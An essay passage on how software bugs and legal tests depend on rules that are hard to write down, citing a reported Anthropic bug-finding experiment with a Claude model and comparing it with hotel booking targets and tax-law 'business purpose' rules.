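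Much ordinary software has rules that nobody has written down. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment which suggests that this makes bugs much harder to find. Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs, each of which broke some rule the software was supposed to follow. In one method, the model tried to write an informal proof that the code was correct and looked for places where the argument failed. This method found all 21 bugs when the researchers supplied the rule, but only eight when the model had to infer it from the code. The comparison probably exaggerates the value of a specification, because supplying the exact rule that a bug breaks also hints at where to look. Even so, the model could follow the reasoning but often couldn't infer what the code was meant to do.

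### What nobody can yet specify

A programmer can specify that a hotel's booking system never gives two guests the same room on the same night. Usefulness to customers is harder to specify, because it depends on people outside the program who may not know what they want until they try it. The engineers in the Qwen Team's conversations often explained what they had wanted only after seeing the assistant's work. The hotel could instead set an exact target, such as having 90% of visitors complete a booking within three minutes. But that target is a proxy for usefulness, and no proof about the code can establish what future visitors will do.

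Tax law has the same difficulty. A proof can show that the French benefits software correctly applies a formula to a family's income and number of children, but not that the family reported its income truthfully. Checking for a "real business purpose" is harder still, because there is no agreed formula even when everyone accepts the facts. Section 7701(o) requires a "substantial purpose" and leaves courts to decide what counts as one.

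Congress can write exact rules, such as the sixteen-day holding period for foreign dividends. A program could check a company's trading records against that rule without error. A company that held its shares for sixteen days purely for the tax credit would correctly pass. Nobody has proved that business purpose can't be defined exactly, but courts and Congress have been trying to define it since Evelyn Gregory's case in 1935.
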